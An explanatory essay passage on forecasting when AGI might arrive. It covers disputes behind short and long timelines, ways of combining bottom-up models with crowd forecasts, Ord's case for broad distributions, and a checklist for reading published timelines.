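In July 2026, Wiblin named four disputes that he thinks divide people who expect superintelligence around 2028 from those who expect it to take another 15 to 25 years. Each dispute corresponds to a part of a trend model.

- The range of skills that AI needs to improve itself affects the time horizon it must reach. AI might need the insight of the very best researchers, or it might manage with mediocre judgement if there were enough copies working fast enough.
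- The abilities that current methods may be unable to teach affect whether reaching that horizon would produce AGI at all. Candidates include learning from a few examples, coping with unfamiliar situations and having original ideas.
- The benefit from training on checkable tasks affects the gap between test tasks and messy work. If the benefit is large, more of the same training might be sufficient. Otherwise AI could become a superhuman coder and still be mediocre at running a small business.
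- A shortage of compute limits the research speed-up. Replacing all of a company's researchers with AI might double the pace of progress or multiply it by 20.

Two forecasters can agree on every measured growth rate and still get dates decades apart because they fill in these parts differently.

Wiblin's timeline shortened by about a year over the first half of 2026, partly because useful AI agents arrived sooner and revenue grew faster than he expected. Neither development settles any of the four disputes. He says he would change his mind substantially if an AI ran a real shop or café at a profit and competed successfully with human managers. AI companies may know more from their own experiments about the effects of training on checkable tasks, but he hasn't seen them publish the results.

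Sarma and colleagues group forecasters by their view of technological change.

- Scaling maximalists think that current methods, with more compute and gradual improvements, will produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. Their example is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.
- Paradigm shift advocates think that AGI also needs new ideas. Those who expect modest innovations to be enough put it in the mid-2030s to 2040s. Those who expect deep learning to hit fundamental limits put it in the 2050s or later. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, who argues that language models lack a working model of the world, belongs to this type.
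- Economic sceptics may expect AGI soon, but they think that regulation, slow-moving organisations and a lack of robots will delay its economic effects until the 2040s or later.

Sarma and colleagues advise against simply averaging the dates because of these differences. Wiblin's list of disputes omits economic adoption because he was asking when AI could automate AI research, so someone planning for unemployment would have to add it.

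An analyst can still put weights on the views. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that scaling maximalists are right about capability and a 60% chance that paradigm shift advocates are. If AGI by 2035 has a 70% chance on the first view and 15% on the second, her overall forecast is 37%. Sarma and colleagues think the most informative test will be whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle truly unfamiliar problems. Suppose such models fail, and she thinks failure was three times as likely if new ideas are needed as if scaling is enough. Her weight on scaling then drops to 18% and her forecast to 25%. She would find it much harder to decide how the same result should change the weights on Metaculus users and superforecasters.

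Many people hold a mixture of these views, so the views aren't a complete set of alternatives. Economic sceptics shouldn't get a share of this sum, because they can hold any view about capability.

### Three ways to combine a model with a crowd

Suppose a model gives AGI a 60% chance by 2035, while a crowd of forecasters gives it 25%. Even after comparing the two forecasts as far as possible, someone may still need a single number.

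She can treat the model as one more forecaster. If five groups average 25%, adding the model with equal weight raises the average to 31%. If only two groups averaged 25%, adding it would raise the average to 37%. She doesn't need an opinion about the model to do this, but the model's influence depends on how many groups she happened to collect.

Alternatively, she can start from the model's 60% and adjust for what it leaves out, as Lifland does. Perhaps she sees a 20% chance that a chip shortage or a missing ability would delay AGI past 2035 in the cases where the model predicts it by then. That leaves 48%. If she also allows a 5% chance of an unexpected breakthrough in the cases where the model doesn't predict AGI by 2035, she adds two points and gets 50%. Other people can dispute each adjustment. She risks adding new obstacles until she gets back to the date she originally believed in.

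Or she can weight the model by the chance that its structure is right, meaning that its calculation would be sound if its inputs were. With even weights, the answer is

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 25% = 42.5%

If she thought the structure had only a 20% chance of being right, she would get 32%. This is the linear pool again, but the weights are now her probabilities that the model is right or wrong, and she can change them as evidence about the model arrives. That makes it the best of the three methods for someone who can judge the model. The result is correct only if 25% is the chance of AGI given that the model is wrong, and a crowd's published forecast usually doesn't assume that the model is wrong.

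### When the crowd has read the model

Forecasters who know about a model may already have moved towards it. Suppose the members of the crowd gave the model a 30% chance of being right and would otherwise have put AGI by 2035 at 10%. Their published forecast is then

0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25%

An analyst who gives the model a 50% chance of being right should combine its 60% with the crowd's 10%, which gives 35%. If she uses the published 25% instead, she gets 42.5%, because she counts the model twice, once directly and once through the crowd.

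This happened to some extent in the XPT. Hadshar reports that teams arguing for shorter timelines cited Cotra's biological anchors report. One team wrote that its higher spending forecasts followed Cotra's reasoning. The tournament forecasts that were put into Cotra's model therefore already reflected some of her own opinion, though probably not much, since the median forecasts were so far from hers.

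The best remedy is to ask forecasters what they would predict if the model were wrong. An analyst can also use forecasts made before the model came out, but those may be out of date. If she can do neither, she should give the model less weight. In the example, a weight of 29% on the model and 71% on the published forecast gives the correct 35%, although in practice she would have to guess how much to reduce the model's weight.

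The crowd can also influence the model, if a modeller settles on guesses that produce a date her colleagues find reasonable. Agreement between the two methods is then weaker evidence than it seems.

### Who should rely on which method

A newcomer usually can't tell whether a particular compute requirement or time horizon is sensible. She should start with an average of recent forecasts from several groups, corrected for differences in how they define AGI, and then read one bottom-up model for the reasoning that an average leaves out. If the average is 25% and the model gives 60%, it's better to check whether her plans work at both numbers than to trust the midpoint.

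A specialist should build her own forecast before looking at the crowd's. Otherwise she can't tell how much of her view is new information. If her result is far from everyone else's, she has a reason to recheck her inputs and her definition of AGI, but she shouldn't automatically move halfway toward the crowd. She should publish her model's output separately from her overall view.

Government planners need to understand what leads to what more than they need a precise date. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating forecasts as scenarios and continuing to support research whatever the forecast. Labour policy can respond to measured changes in jobs and wages, but retraining programmes and unemployment insurance take years to set up, so governments have to start on them before those changes appear.

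Some spending, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI systems, is useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Sarma and colleagues suggest setting clear triggers for reassessing plans but warn against making a policy response automatic. AI has already passed several thresholds that once seemed remarkable without any dramatic change in policy, and people argue about what each threshold means when AI reaches it.

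### Planning on a broad distribution

Ord thinks most people should stop trying to decide whether short or long timelines are correct. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay from March 2026, he argues that lasting disagreement among experts calls for a broad distribution. To be confident in a narrow range of years, someone would have to think that an equally well-informed person was very unlikely to see the matter more clearly than she does, even though this should happen about half the time.

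Many of those experts' individual distributions are also broad. Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at almost all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance of it arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord divides the forecast into US presidential terms, giving 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later. Planning only for the next term, the most likely one, would ignore almost two thirds of the probability.

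Ord also suggests that a reasonable option is simply to mix the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil for AI that can do 99% of remote jobs, which would be a linear pool. But mixing forecasts that use different definitions produces a distribution that is broader than it should be.

A broad distribution of arrival dates changes which projects are worth starting. Ord points out that if AGI takes until 2035, different companies may lead the field, China may make far better chips, and public opinion may allow laws that seem impossible today. Projects that take years, such as founding a research field or training students, could then be worthwhile. He thinks there is about a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. On Kokotajlo's forecast, it would keep slightly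 less than half.

There are still good reasons to favour preparing for early dates. The world is least prepared for them, and fewer people are working on the risks now than probably will be later, so each person's contribution may count for more. Ord accepts both points, and says the second sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late. If having fewer people doubles the value of work that helps now, a five-year project with a one in five chance of coming too late must otherwise be 2.5 times as valuable to compete. Early dates also remain plausible. Wiblin quotes Christiano, writing in a personal capacity in March 2026, as saying that timelines of one to four years are consistent with existing trends.

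Sarma and colleagues describe a similar argument about government. If AGI comes early and finds governments unprepared, the harm could be severe, while preparing too soon mostly means paying early for useful expertise. But they also give the case against overpreparing. Hasty rules can protect large companies from smaller rivals and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions lost as a result. The threat of catastrophe can also seem to justify almost any amount of spending.

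Ord suggests dividing the work. He thinks governments and academics do too little to prepare for AGI arriving early, while people who already work on AI risk may do too little that would help after five years or more. That seems right, because the best next project depends on what others are already doing as well as on the timeline. A person who gives AGI by 2030 only a 20% chance could still reasonably spend all her time preparing for it if hardly anyone else were doing so.

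### A checklist for any published timeline

1. Write down what has to happen for the forecast to come true, including whether it requires robots, widespread use or economic growth.
2. Find out when the forecasters answered, which may be years before publication.
3. Look for conditions, such as "if AGI arrives this century", and convert the forecast into an unconditional one.
4. Read the 10% and 90% years as well as the median.
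5. Check whether the number is a model's output, a person's overall view or an analyst's interpretation of a loose remark.
6. In a model, find the input that moves the date most and compare it with the latest data. Sarma and colleagues rate compute trends as a robust signal, the continuation of scaling laws as a medium one and specific dates as a weak one.
7. In an average, remove one group at a time and see how far the result moves.
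8. Check whether the forecasters had read any of the other forecasts you are using.
9. Look for something that could happen in the next two years that would change the forecast. If there isn't anything, give it less weight.
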